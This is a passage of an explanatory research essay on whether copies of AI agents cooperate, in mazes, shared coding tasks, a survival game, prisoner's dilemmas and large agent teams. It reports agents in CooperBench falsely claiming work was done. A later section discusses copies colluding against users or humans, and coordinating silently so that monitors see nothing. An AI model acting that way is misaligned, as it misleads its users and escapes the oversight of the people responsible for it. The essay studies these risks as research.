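The start and the goal gave neither copy a reason to notice that they were reading coordinates in different orders, because (1,1) and (5,5) name the same cells either way. The first misunderstanding came next to the start, when the first copy reported that (1,2) was open, meaning row 1, column 2. The second copy took this to be row 2, column 1, where its own map showed a wall. The first copy added to the confusion by wrongly reporting that (2,1) was open too, although its map didn't show that cell.

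Despite having identical weights, the two copies chose different conventions for the order of row and column in coordinates. Their agreement on the start and the goal seemed to show that they understood each other, but it couldn't reveal the mismatch because both cells were on the diagonal, where the row and column numbers are equal. Asking about a cell off the diagonal or saying which number was the row could have exposed it.

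To see whether such habits matter in general, Davidson and colleagues sampled 50 conversations from each of 53 pairings and had language models look for signs of grounding. A pair could earn up to eight points. Each agent could earn one point for agreeing on the start and goal, one for sharing its map, and one for trying to merge the two maps. The pair earned two more points if it merged the maps at the outset, or one if it merged them gradually. Pairings with higher grounding scores solved the mazes better (correlation 0.69).

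Pairs that planned more than three moves ahead averaged 0.75, compared with 0.47 for pairs that worked out their route as they went. Planning ahead helped only pairs that had grounded their maps, since an agent can hardly plan a route through cells it hasn't asked about. In a statistical model that controlled for the agents' strength, planning brought no benefit at a grounding score of zero and raised the result by about 0.24 at the maximum score. These are correlations, and a moderately strong unmeasured factor could weaken them, so they are best read alongside experiments that change how a conversation begins.

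### The first message

The opening message differed a great deal between models. OpenAI's o3 typically stated its coordinate scheme and position, proposed a move and asked for the missing cells. GPT-4.1 mini explained what the symbols meant but gave no coordinate scheme and didn't clearly state where it was.

This affected how well the two models did together. They solved 52% of the mazes when o3 spoke first and 31% when GPT-4.1 mini did. In the second case, o3 partly copied its partner's style. It still proposed coordinates, but it planned only the next few steps and no longer tried to establish the whole map. The people solving Garrod and Anderson's mazes also followed their partners' descriptions, which is useful when the first description is good.

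Davidson and colleagues tested this further with *relay inference*, in which one model starts the conversation and another takes over. In one version, o3 talked with a weak model for two, four, six or eight turns before a second copy of the weak model replaced it. A single opening message from o3 substantially improved the results for both GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. o3 had seen only its half of the maze when it wrote that message, so it couldn't have passed on the solution. When two weak copies started badly and o3 was brought in later, it helped less the longer they had talked.

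The weaker models could do much of the work once o3 had set up a common language. This fits the view that models can cooperate but lack the habit of checking. It fits equally well with the view that cooperation comes from outside rules, because o3's message was a small protocol that the weaker models only had to follow.

#### Strangers in the maze

The pairings also give no sign that a copy makes a better partner than a different model. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 each solved 23% of the mazes with a copy. Paired with each other, they solved 25% when Claude began and 33% when GPT-4.1 began, with margins of error of up to nine points. Claude Sonnet 4 did much better with Gemini 2.5 Flash, solving 75% of the mazes when Gemini began. Two copies of Claude sometimes kept asking each other to confirm the last move. At other times they split up to explore separately, which the grading method counted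 as a failure, so Claude's score with a copy is probably too low.

The odds of a disagreement were 40% lower in pairs of copies than in comparable mixed pairs. But weak models also seemed to disagree less, apparently because they were more compliant, so few disagreements can mean either that two agents understand each other or that neither has questioned a mistake. Grok 3 mini was a good partner partly because it challenged wrong moves. When Gemini 2.5 Flash objected to a correct move, Grok went back over the map with it until Gemini acknowledged its mistake.

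### Two programmers who cannot see each other's work

Developers are more likely to have copies write software than solve a maze. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives pairs of agents 652 programming tasks based on 12 real software libraries. Each agent has to add a different feature to the same code. Each works in a separate copy of the code that it can't show the other, but they can exchange messages at any time. When both have finished, a program merges their changes, and the pair succeeds only if the merged code passes the tests for both features.

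The features are small, averaging about 52 changed lines, and the researchers made sure that every pair can work together. But in 77.3% of the tasks, the researchers' own solutions change overlapping code. For comparison, a single agent builds both features.

| Model | One agent doing both jobs (%) | Two copies (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48 | 28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47 | 26 |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36 | 14 |
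| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 22 | 13 |
| Qwen3-30B | 6 | 5 |

Across the five models, single agents completed 1,039 tasks and pairs completed 558, or 46% fewer. The gap was largest on tasks of medium difficulty. In a smaller test on 46 tasks, the success rate fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four.

A later version of the study makes it less likely that the pairs failed because of the test's rules or the extra work that comes with dividing any job. Under the same constraints, pairs of human developers solved nine tasks in ten, whereas the agents solved about three in ten. When Khatua and colleagues looked only at tasks in which each agent could write its own feature alone, the best models still failed about half of them as a pair.

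#### Why the messages did not help

The agents used up to 20% of their steps on messages, yet GPT-5's pairs succeeded in 27.9% of the tasks whether or not they could talk. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did slightly worse with messages than without. Talking didn't help partly because the benchmark automatically repairs simple clashes when it merges the code. Before any repairs, messages raised GPT-5's success from 13.9% to 20.4%, but the automatic repairs removed that advantage. Talking had mostly helped the agents avoid clashes that a program could fix.

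Khatua and colleagues found that the agents were fairly good at agreeing on where to edit, but much worse at agreeing on what the code should do. Pairs that exchanged a plan in the first turn had clashing edits in 29.4% of cases, compared with 51.5% for other pairs. Naming exact lines also helped.

In one task, two agents had to extend a function that groups items in a list, for example users by city. One was to add an option controlling whether "CA" and "ca" count as different cities, and the other an option to reverse the order of the groups. They exchanged ten messages totalling more than 3,000 words, mostly about which lines each would edit. To avoid a clash, the second agent also wrote the first agent's option into its own version. It then reported that the option was on by default. The option should have been off, as the first agent had said, but neither noticed the contradiction. They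 had confirmed that they agreed on the line numbers, but hadn't done the same for how the code should behave.

The instructions may have steered the agents that way. They told the agents to prevent clashes, share exact line ranges and divide each file into sections, but gave no comparable advice about agreeing on values and behaviour. The researchers had refined these instructions over several rounds and found that wording made only a marginal difference. It remains unclear what would happen if the instructions emphasised agreeing on values and behaviour.

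The researchers also read 50 failed runs to find the underlying causes. In 42% of them, one agent had explained what it was doing and the other carried on as if it hadn't. In 32%, an agent broke a promise. One said it would add a check at lines 100 to 104 and later reported it as finished, but the merged code had no such check. In the remaining 26%, the agents failed to communicate. For instance, one asked "Which approach would you prefer?" and never got an answer.

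Grounding in Clark and Brennan's sense would address the unanswered question and some of the mistaken expectations. It can't prevent a broken promise, because an agent can fail to keep a promise that both agents understand perfectly, so the partner needs something to check. Khatua and colleagues suggest that agents paste the actual first line of a function into the conversation instead of describing it. The models were capable of doing similar things unprompted, though they rarely did. In some successful runs, for example, one agent set out two complete ways of dividing the work, and the other only had to choose.

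### A world in which talking matters

Talking made a much larger difference in a survival game. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models in teams of three copies in ALEM, a world modelled on the video game Craftax, where players gather materials, make tools, build and fight. The models were all released by spring 2026, and none had trained in the game.

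Some targets in ALEM need two or three agents to act on them in the same step. Others need a handover, in which one agent starts mining a rock and another must finish within a short time. The agents also have different roles. On the hardest setting, a specialist always succeeds at its own kind of work, while any other agent succeeds at it one time in ten. The scores below are percentages of the maximum reward on that setting, split into tasks that need coordination and the rest of the game.

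| Team | Coordination (%) | Rest of the game (%) | Total (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 17.5 | 13.8 | 15.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.2 | 11.8 | 8.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 8.8 | 7.3 | 8.0 |
| Average of 13 language models | 6.9 | 5.6 | 6.2 |
| Agents trained in the game for 100 million steps | 5.6 | 12.2 | 9.4 |
| Agents trained in the game for 1 billion steps | 17.6 | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| Three people | 18.9 | 24.4 | 22.1 |

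Three of the researchers were the human players. They played one session of at most two hours and completed only 455 of the 10,000 steps, so their score is a rough and probably low estimate of how well people can do.

Gemini 3.1 Pro, with no practice, matched teams that had practised together in this world for a billion steps. This strongly supports the view that cooperation can come with general ability. GPT-5.4's results support the opposite view, that collaboration is a separate skill. It came second among the language models in the rest of the game but scored below several much smaller models on coordination. That low score may be partly because it chose to work separately, which can also earn a team points.

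Tessera and colleagues then took away parts of the scaffold, which normally gave the agents a message channel, a private notepad and time to reason before each move, one at a time. They couldn't switch Gemini's reasoning off completely through its interface, so they set it to the minimum.

| Scaffold | Gemini 3.1 Pro: coordination / rest (%) | Gemma 4 31B: coordination / rest (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 17.5 / 13.8 | 8.8 / 7.3 |
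| Without messages | 5.3 / 11.6 | 3.8 / 8.3 |
| Without the notepad | 13.1 / 13.6 | 8.6 / 8.6 |
| With little or no reasoning | 9.7 / 10.3 | 5.5 / 4.6 |

Without messages, both models lost more than half of their coordination score but relatively little of their other scores. Joint actions depend on timing, which Gemini discussed in 35.7% of its messages and Gemma in 21.7%.

The notepad improved Gemini's average, though the effect is uncertain with only ten games, and it made almost no difference to Gemma. Gemini wrote ordered plans in 68.7% of its notes, sometimes with an action for each turn, such as acting on turn 9, walking west on turn 10 and giving wood to a teammate on turn 11. Gemma mostly wrote down its position and condition, which the game would show it again on the next turn. Reasoning was the only part whose removal lowered both scores for both models.

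Messages probably helped more here than in the programming tasks because the agents had to agree on a place and a time, as in "Mine this rock on turn 12", and could see within a few turns whether the plan had worked. In *CooperBench*, agents couldn't see their partner's work until the end. The agents in the game also had much of their common ground in advance, because they were told how many agents each target needed. When Gemma received the rules of Craftax but not this information, its coordination score was 0.7% instead of 8.8%.

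Mixed teams did worse in this world than in the mazes. Six teams of three different models scored on average 3.3 percentage points lower on coordination than the average of the same models in teams of copies, and 1.1 points higher in the rest of the game. In a maze, one capable partner can set up the conversation for both, but a joint action in this world fails if any member misses its turn, so a strong member can't make up for a weak one in the same way. This would explain the result without assuming any special understanding between copies.

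### Does the gap close as models improve?

GPT-5, the strongest model in the maze study, did almost as well with a copy as alone. It solved 97% of the mazes with a copy, and its failures occurred because the grading method didn't recognise its notation. It also did nearly as well with a copy as alone in mazes of eight by eight and ten by ten cells, where the other models tested did worse with a copy. In one opening message, it wrote that r1c1 was the top-left cell and that the letters stood for row and column, which rules out the mistake that made the two copies of Grok 3 fail.

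The programming gap has narrowed as well. In May 2026 the benchmark's website published results for GPT-5.5 (CooperBench, 2026). One agent doing both jobs completed 56% of the tasks, and two copies completed 51%. Pairs succeeded about 92% as often as a single agent, up from 58% with GPT-5. The remaining difference is small enough that chance could explain much of it.

But the newer pairs also had better tools. They shared Git, a program that let each agent fetch the other's changes, so they no longer had to rely on descriptions. Nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the model without testing GPT-5.5 under the old conditions and GPT-5 under the new ones. Git also introduced a new kind of failure. In 32% of the pairs, both agents ended up with identical code, typically after fetching each other's work until one feature had replaced the other. A team with a leader and shared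 notes completed 61%, more than the single agent.

A shrinking gap between solo and paired performance also doesn't always mean that a model has learned to collaborate. The gap disappears when a task is so easy that the model always solves it, alone or with a partner. It also disappears when the task is too hard, as with Qwen3-30B, which completed 6% of the programming tasks alone and 5% as a pair. Larger models aren't reliably better at teamwork either. In ALEM, Gemma 4 26B scored 9.5% on coordination, about the same as Gemma 4 31B (8.8%) and Qwen3.5-122B (8.3%).

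Developers have since replaced most of the models that showed the largest gaps. All the maze results come from models released in 2025 or earlier, and the 20-point loss in programming comes from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. None of these results come from GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1, the models that did so well with unseen partners in Overcooked and Yokai. The older findings are good evidence that a model can fail with a copy at a task it can do alone, but we can't infer much from them about how often this happens with the best current models.

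### An experiment that would settle it

A better test would use several generations of models from the same company and adjust the difficulty for each, so that every model solves about 80% of the tasks when it has all the information. A pair that understood each other perfectly should then also solve about 80%, so any shortfall could be compared between weak and strong models. The single agent should have to commit to one move at a time, as the pair does, and the instructions shouldn't tell the models to hurry.

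The tasks should allow misunderstandings that neither copy will notice by accident, such as a maze whose start and goal coordinates are the same in either order, or two files that use one word in different senses. Pairs of copies would attempt the tasks under three sets of instructions. The first would only describe the task. The second would add a general sentence, such as "make sure you both mean the same thing before you act", without saying what might go wrong. The third would prescribe a complete format for coordinates, terms and promises. Pairs of humans should take the same test, to show how much of the shortfall comes from dividing the work at all.

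Comparing the plain instructions with the general sentence would show whether models cooperate by default or only when reminded, provided their developers hadn't trained them to work with copies. If only the complete format helped, the improvement would come mostly from its rules. If model pairs fell well short even with the format, while human pairs did not, developers would have reason to train the missing skill directly.

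## Do copies cooperate when their interests differ?

The copies in the mazes, the programming tasks and the survival game gained from the same result. That isn't true when one copy bargains for a buyer and another for the seller. Copies working for the same company can also have conflicting goals. For example, a manager may ask one copy to make a program faster and another to keep its running costs down. A developer may also train each copy with rewards only for its own results, so it gets no reward for helping the others.

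Even when their interests conflict, two copies of an AI system could have a reason to cooperate that unrelated systems lack, because each can expect the other to reason as it does.

### The prisoner's dilemma against a copy

Economists study such conflicts with the *prisoner's dilemma*. Two players each choose, at the same time and without talking, whether to cooperate or defect. The table gives one player's payoff, and the same table applies to the other player.

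| Player's choice | The copy cooperates | The copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 5 | 1 |

A player earns more by defecting whatever the copy does: 5 instead of 3 if the copy cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if it defects. But if both defect for this reason, each earns 1, when each could have earned 3 if both had cooperated.

Let *p* be the probability that the copy makes the same choice as the player, whichever choice that is. A player who follows *evidential decision theory* treats their own choice as evidence of the copy's, so they expect 3*p* from cooperating. Defecting earns 1 if the copy also defects and 5 if it cooperates, which averages *p* + 5(1 − *p*), or 5 − 4*p*. Cooperating is better when 3*p* > 5 − 4*p*, which is when *p* is above 5/7, or about 71%.

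Under *causal decision theory*, a player judges a choice only by what it causes. The player can't influence the copy, so the copy cooperates with some fixed probability *q*. Cooperating then earns 3*q*, and defecting earns 5*q* + (1 − *q*), which is always *q* + 1 more. A causal reasoner therefore defects even when certain that the copy will do the same.

The dispute is closely related to an older puzzle, Newcomb's problem, as Steven Brams noted in 1975 and David Lewis in 1979. You can take either a closed box alone or both that box and a second one containing a thousand dollars. A reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box only if it predicted that you would take that box alone. Taking both boxes always adds a thousand dollars, yet people who take both usually find the closed box empty. In the prisoner's dilemma, the copy's cooperation corresponds to the million dollars,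 and the gain from defecting corresponds to the extra thousand.

Critics of evidential reasoning object that it confuses causing a good result with receiving good news. Suppose a gene causes both a liking for cigarettes and lung disease, while smoking itself does no harm. Someone who gives up smoking for their health would then gain nothing, because quitting doesn't change whether they have the gene. Critics of causal reasoning object that two copies that follow it predictably earn 1 each, while two evidential copies earn 3 each. Lewis, who sided with the causal view, would answer that each player still did the best it could, given what the other was going to do.

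The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter argued for cooperation in 1983. He called players *superrational* if they assume that equally good reasoners will all reach the same answer, and so pick the answer that is best when everybody picks it. Hofstadter asked 20 acquaintances to choose once between cooperating and defecting, and applied each person's choice against all 19 others, with the payoffs above in dollars. Fourteen defected and earned $43 each, while the six who cooperated earned $15 each. If everyone had cooperated, each would have earned $57. Intelligent people evidently don't reason similarly enough for superrationality to work, but copies of a model might.

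Two players can often make the same choice without the evidential argument applying to them. Suppose two models each defect in 95% of games, at random and independently of each other. They make the same choice 90.5% of the time, well above 5/7. But a model that cooperates meets a defector in 95% of games, so cooperating earns 0.15 on average and defecting earns 1.2. The 5/7 threshold applies only if, as far as the player can tell, the partner is more likely to cooperate when the player decides to.

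Two copies with identical prompts and no randomness meet that condition perfectly, since both carry out the same calculation. Copies with different users may not, because either user can add "always defect" to the prompt, and that copy's choice then no longer tracks the other's, even though their weights are the same. If one copy is buying and the other is selling, they have different options, so it isn't clear what making the same choice would mean.

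### Agents that see only how alike they are

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, avoid the dispute about decision theory by looking at the people who build the agents. Each builder submits a policy. The two agents then see a single number measuring how differently the policies make the decision at hand, and each chooses whether to cooperate. Because a builder's choice of policy affects the number the other agent sees, even a builder who counts only causal effects can have a reason to submit a cooperative policy.

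Earlier researchers let each program read the other's complete code. A program could then cooperate with exact copies of itself and defect against everything else. But builders rarely reveal all their code, and a neural network can't easily take in another network as large as itself.

One of the researchers' examples shows why a single number, the measured difference between two policies, can be enough for cooperation. Each agent earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector earns 4 and a lone cooperator earns 0. Each policy cooperates if the measured difference is no higher than its threshold. That difference is the gap between the two thresholds plus a random error between 0 and 1. If both builders set the threshold at 1, both agents always cooperate and earn 3. If one builder lowers the threshold to 0.9, that builder's agent defects in 20% of games and gains an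 average of 0.2 per game. But the gap of 0.1 also makes the other agent defect in 10% of games, which loses the first agent an average of 0.3. Its average payoff falls to 2.9, so the builder would have done better to keep the threshold at 1.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, with a suitable measure of difference, such agents can sustain the same outcomes as agents that read each other's code, namely all those that give each player at least what it could secure against an opponent trying to minimise its payoff. These outcomes include both mutual cooperation and mutual defection, so the theorem shows that cooperation is possible but does not predict that agents will cooperate.

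Oesterheld and colleagues trained pairs of neural networks on a harder version of the dilemma, in which cooperating is itself a complicated task. Full cooperation was worth −1 to each player and mutual defection −5. When the networks started from scratch and took turns adapting to each other, they generally ended up defecting, and in each of 26 runs at least one of them scored below −5. In another 28 runs, each network was first trained to do well against a copy of itself and against random opponents. The networks cooperated almost fully after this preparation, but they cooperated less once each trained for its own gain. Of these 28 runs, 26 ended in partial cooperation, and the average score was about −2.77.

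This supports the view that cooperation has to be trained, at least in networks that have had no other training. Language models have had other training, which includes text about the prisoner's dilemma and often about Hofstadter too.

### Telling language models that they face themselves

In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) used a *public goods game*, in which players can add to a shared pool. In each of 20 rounds, each player received 10 points and decided how many to contribute. The researchers multiplied the pool by 1.6 and divided it equally. With two players, each contributed point returns 0.8 to its giver, so a player always ends up with slightly more by keeping it. But if the other player were a copy sure to match every contribution, each point would return 1.6.

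In the first experiment, GPT-4o played Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick played Qwen3. The researchers told the models either that they faced "another AI agent" or, falsely, that they faced themselves. They also told each model to put the common good first or its own points first, or gave it neither instruction. The false claim usually lowered contributions from models told to serve the common good, and it raised contributions from models told to be selfish. When both players had selfish instructions, it raised GPT-4o's contributions by 3.0 points and Claude's by 3.3, but Llama 4 showed no such pattern.

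Much of this effect depended on how the researchers ran the game. They had reminded Claude about its opponent every round, and Claude occasionally remarked on the reminders. In a second experiment, the researchers reworded the instructions, dropped the reminders and stopped asking for reasons, and the two increases shrank to 0.1 and 0.5 points.

Only the third experiment used real copies, with four copies of one model in each game. Claude copies instructed to serve the common good gave up to 2.5 points more when told that their partners were copies. Qwen3 copies instructed to be selfish also gave more, Llama 4 copies instructed to be selfish gave less, and GPT-4o copies showed no significant change. Telling a model that its partners are copies can therefore change how much it gives, but not in a consistent direction.

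Models may cooperate with copies of themselves because they expect copies to choose as they do, rather than out of extra loyalty to their own kind. In *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, Za, Panos and Čuhel analysed more than 200,000 decisions by seven models. They found that models cooperated as much with a stranger as with a copy when the partner's choices matched their own.

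#### How alike is alike enough?

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) had nine models play a single prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. They told the models how similar the other agent's decision-making was to their own, as a percentage from 0% to 100%. When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. When it did, six of the nine always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%.

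With these payoffs, the calculation that gave a threshold of 5/7 above gives 3/4. The researchers' own theory gives 1/2, because it treats the similarity percentage as the chance that the partner will follow a player who changes plan, and assumes that the partner otherwise sticks to the old plan. If both were going to defect, a player who switches to cooperation gets 2 when the partner follows and 0 when it doesn't, instead of a certain 1. Most models that calculated an expected payoff similarly assumed that a partner who didn't match them would defect.

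The other models behaved differently. GPT-5.4 mini defected even at 100% similarity, typically reasoning, as a causal decision theorist would, that it had no control over the other agent. Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation peaked at 70% of its decisions at 80% similarity, then gradually fell to zero.

In their written reasoning, the models regularly mentioned their own payoff and hardly ever mentioned the welfare of both players. They mentioned superrational arguments more often as similarity rose. This looks like the first answer, in which cooperation comes from general reasoning. Kundu and colleagues also cite Anthropic's evaluations of Claude Opus 4.7, in which more capable models had attitudes more favourable to evidential decision theory. If models act on these attitudes, copies of more capable models may cooperate more.

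But Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded to a high similarity score even when the prompt explained that it came from comparing random coin tosses. The models also overestimated how similar they were to other models. On a very hard exam, different models often gave different answers, and models that saw a similarity score based on those disagreements almost always defected. They averaged 1.02 points, where mutual defection gives each model 1 point and mutual cooperation gives each 2. When the models instead judged similarity themselves, after reading each other's answers and reasoning, they rated it much higher and averaged 1.62 points. They did better because both sides overestimated their similarity. A dishonest user could exploit this overestimate by making an agent sound like its partner and telling it to defect.

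Models can also work out for themselves how similar they are. In *A game theory for foundation models shows new paths to rational cooperation*, Meulemans, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) report that agents that planned ahead consistently settled on cooperation in simple dilemmas. In their theory, such an agent is uncertain how it makes decisions, and learns about this as it learns about the world. If its partner seems to behave similarly, the agent's own decision to cooperate is evidence that the partner will cooperate too.

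### Do models that reason more take more?

Groups raise the same problem as pairs, but each member has less influence on the result. In GovSim, which Piatti and colleagues introduced in 2024, five agents fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. The fish left at the end of each month double, up to that limit, so the agents can together take 50 tons a month indefinitely. Most models of the time overfished until the stock collapsed, and even the best kept it alive in fewer than 54% of runs. The agents did better when the prompt made them consider what would happen if everyone took as much as they did, which is close to Hofstadter's argument. The models apparently didn't reason this way without a hint.

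Newer models reason much more before they act. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this helps them cooperate. Seven agents running the same model played 15 rounds of a public goods game in which each agent had 20 tokens to keep or contribute. Before each round, the agents chose between a group whose members could reward or punish each other at their own expense and a group whose members could not. The prompts gave the rules but no goal.

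| Players | Average contribution (out of 20) | Contributions of 5 or less (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51 |
| o3-mini, low reasoning effort | 9.3 | 7 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 30 |
| People in an earlier experiment | 18.3 | not reported |

The older models without extended reasoning contributed more, and Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that cooperation doesn't follow naturally from greater capability. When o1-mini gave nothing, its stated reason was that this would maximise its own payoff, a goal nobody had asked it to pursue. But more reasoning didn't always mean less cooperation, since o3-mini's average contribution rose with its reasoning effort. The researchers could afford only one run at high effort and one with o1-preview.

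Results from newer models make reasoning seem even less likely to be the cause. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and other models in four games, including the prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game. The recent models nearly always defected in a single round, and Gemini 3 Flash did so whether its reasoning was on or off. However, the researchers had told every model to maximise its own points, which in a single round requires defecting unless the model has reason to think its partner will choose as it does.

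In the models tested so far, shared weights don't outweigh conflicting instructions, which is one of the points on which the three answers disagree. A model that has to earn points for itself competes with a copy much as it would with a stranger, unless someone gives it evidence that their choices are correlated.

Cooperation rates also depend on details that should make no difference. *More at Stake* (2026) reports that when no payoff in a repeated prisoner's dilemma was larger than 1, all five models tested cooperated more with a selfish persona than with a cooperative one. With larger payoffs, Claude and Gemini did the reverse. A cooperation rate from one experiment is therefore a poor guide to how the same model will act elsewhere.

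### Making cooperation pay

Tewolde and colleagues then changed the rules of the games in four ways. In *repetition*, the same players meet again and remember earlier rounds. In *reputation*, players change partners but can see how each new partner treated others. *Mediation* lets players delegate their choice to a third party that follows a published rule, such as cooperating only if every player delegates. *Contracts* let players agree on payments that depend on each player's actions. The agents themselves proposed and voted on the mediators and contracts.

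The table shows how much of the possible gain the models achieved, from 0% if everyone defects to 100% if everyone cooperates. The last column gives the result after a simulation in which models that earned more became more common.

| Rules | Mixed population (%) | After selection (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Single round | 7 | 2 |
| Reputation, with the record of partners' partners | 23 | not measured |
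| Reputation, with the player's own record only | 32 | not measured |
| Repetition | 59 | 99 |
| Mediation | 70 | 100 |
| Contract | 80 | 100 |

The models and their selfish instructions were the same in every row, so the improvement came from the rules, as expected from the third answer. The rules also changed which models selection removed. In a single round, it removed the more cooperative models because the others exploited them. Under the three stronger sets of rules, it removed the models that kept defecting because their partners stopped cooperating with them.

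Cooperation also depended on the models' ability. Tewolde and colleagues prove that simple strategies can sustain full cooperation under all the main mechanisms, yet the models did badly with reputation, and even worse when they had more information about other players' pasts. GPT-4o also did much worse than the newer models under mediation. Contracts, the most effective mechanism, depend on someone who can make the players pay. A company can enforce payment among its own copies, but copies that belong to different companies would need a court or some other authority that both companies accept.

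In an earlier experiment, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) applied selection to strategies instead of models. All the agents in a society were copies of one model. Each could give away some of its resources, and the recipient got twice the amount given. The better-off half survived, and new agents wrote their own strategies after seeing the survivors'. Societies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more cooperative than those of Gemini 1.5 Flash, which did better than those of GPT-4o. Results also varied between runs of the same model, so copies can develop very different habits depending on which strategies they happen to inherit.

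All these games have short rules and exact payoffs. The Concordia contest, which Smith and colleagues described in 2025, came closer to ordinary life. Entrants built agents on language models, and the organisers placed them with unfamiliar partners in unfamiliar situations, such as negotiations and joint projects that only succeed if enough people take part. The agents were far from cooperating reliably, especially when they had to persuade others or enforce a norm. The contest took place in 2024, so its results are weak evidence about today's models, but its method is a better test of whether cooperation generalises than a game described in every model's training data.

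### Cooperation at other people's expense

In the story behind the prisoner's dilemma, the police are better off if the two suspects fail to cooperate. Kundu and colleagues included a similar case in their experiments, a game in which two sellers each set a price between 2 and 5. The sellers do best jointly if both charge 5, but each can gain by undercutting the other, which drives the price down to 2. Cooperating here means keeping the price high, but customers would prefer the sellers to compete. In the researchers' theory, a similarity above two thirds is enough to sustain the high price. They warn that similar agents may collude against their users or third parties.

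Ngo raises a larger version of this concern in *AGI safety from first principles*, arguing that AGIs whose goals conflict with people's would have a reason to join forces against humans. This could happen even if the AGIs wanted different things. One might want computing power and another might want to avoid being shut down, but human control stands in the way of both. Their alliance might end once humans lost control.

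Copies could find it easier to cooperate than other systems do. If training gave a model an unwanted goal that concerns the world at large, all its copies would share that goal, even while working for rival users. They might also be able to cooperate without communicating, because each copy could expect the others to reason as it does and act on that expectation. People monitoring the agents' conversations would then see no sign of the cooperation.

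Experiments give mixed evidence on whether models can coordinate when they have a reason to. Many models can recognise that a similar partner will probably choose as they do, and act on this for their own benefit, but they do so unreliably. Kundu and colleagues found cooperation much harder to achieve with more than one partner. Copies that don't communicate also face the problem of the lever game, because they have to choose the same plan and the same moment to act.

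There is less evidence about the motive. In all the language-model experiments above, the players' interests came from the prompt or from the points in the game, so the results can't show whether copies would put a shared goal of their own ahead of their users' instructions. An experimenter could study this by training a harmless preference into a model, such as a liking for one supplier, and then having two copies negotiate for users who both want something else. If the copies steered the deal towards that supplier more often than either would when paired with a different model, they would be cooperating at their users' expense.

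## What carries large teams: the agents' ability or the rules they are given?

Two agents in a maze only have to keep track of each other. A team of *n* agents contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so 10,000 agents form 49,995,000 pairs. If one agent is an orchestrator and the others deal only with it, the team needs *n* − 1 links, or 9,999. The software engineer Frederick Brooks used this count of pairs in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) to explain why adding people to a late software project can make it later.

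An orchestrator reduces the number of links between agents but can become a bottleneck. If each of 9,999 workers sends it 200 words an hour, it has to read about two million words an hour. A team can add layers of managers that each oversee ten agents. Three such layers below the orchestrator are enough for 10,000 workers, but a message between two workers may then pass through seven other agents, and each can distort it. Large teams therefore also use shared records and automatic checks, which let agents work together without exchanging messages.

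### How lists, locks and tests replace messages

In Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, a lead agent can delegate to teammates that work in parallel, as Osmani (2026) describes in *Claude Code Swarms*. The result depends heavily on how well the lead divides the job. For example, if one agent builds an online shop's basket and another builds its checkout, somebody has to tell both how the shop stores prices.

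A *shared task list* lets workers find their own tasks. Each entry records whether its task is free, taken or finished, and which tasks must come first. A worker looks for a free task that is ready to start and marks it as taken. Two workers might read the list at the same time and take the same task. A database prevents this with a *transaction*, which checks that the task is free and marks it as taken in one indivisible step.

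A *file lock* does the same for a file. A worker locks the file before editing it, and the others wait until the worker releases it. Locks usually expire after a while, in case a worker crashes while holding one. Because locks make workers queue, many teams give each worker a separate copy of the code and combine the copies later.

*Merge rules* control how the copies are combined. When a worker asks to add its changes to the main version, a program merges them, runs *automatic tests* and accepts the changes only if every test passes. No worker has to convince another that its code works. However, the tests catch only the mistakes someone thought to test for. The two coding agents described earlier disagreed about a default setting without noticing, and only a test of that setting would have caught the disagreement.

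Software can enforce a lock or a merge rule even on a worker that doesn't understand what the rule is for. Dividing a job well takes much more ability, so a team that relies on an orchestrator to do it still depends on how capable the orchestrator's model is.

### Ten thousand agents on one problem

In September 2026, about 10,000 agents running an internal OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours. The problem asks whether a smoothly moving fluid can reach infinite speed in a finite time. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), staff divided the agents into groups whose members could message each other. Some groups received versions of the question aimed at proving that the fluid stays smooth, and others received versions aimed at disproving it.

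Staff steered the work through several decisions. They set some easier problems alongside the major ones, and nearly 100 agents solved one of these, about a fluid without viscosity, in roughly 50 hours. Staff then judged Navier–Stokes the most promising of the major problems, moved agents to it and gave them that solution. During the run, they switched to a further trained version of the model. They also used Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, to collect each group's most useful ideas and pass them on in new prompts, which guided the group that succeeded. Quanta Magazine reports that the mathematics relied heavily on a strategy that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed.

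The agents sent 2.7 million messages while working on Navier–Stokes, about 270 per agent, or three an hour. One message between every pair of agents would have taken nearly 50 million. The agents also produced about 130 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of output, roughly 48,000 for every message, so most of the work took place within individual agents.

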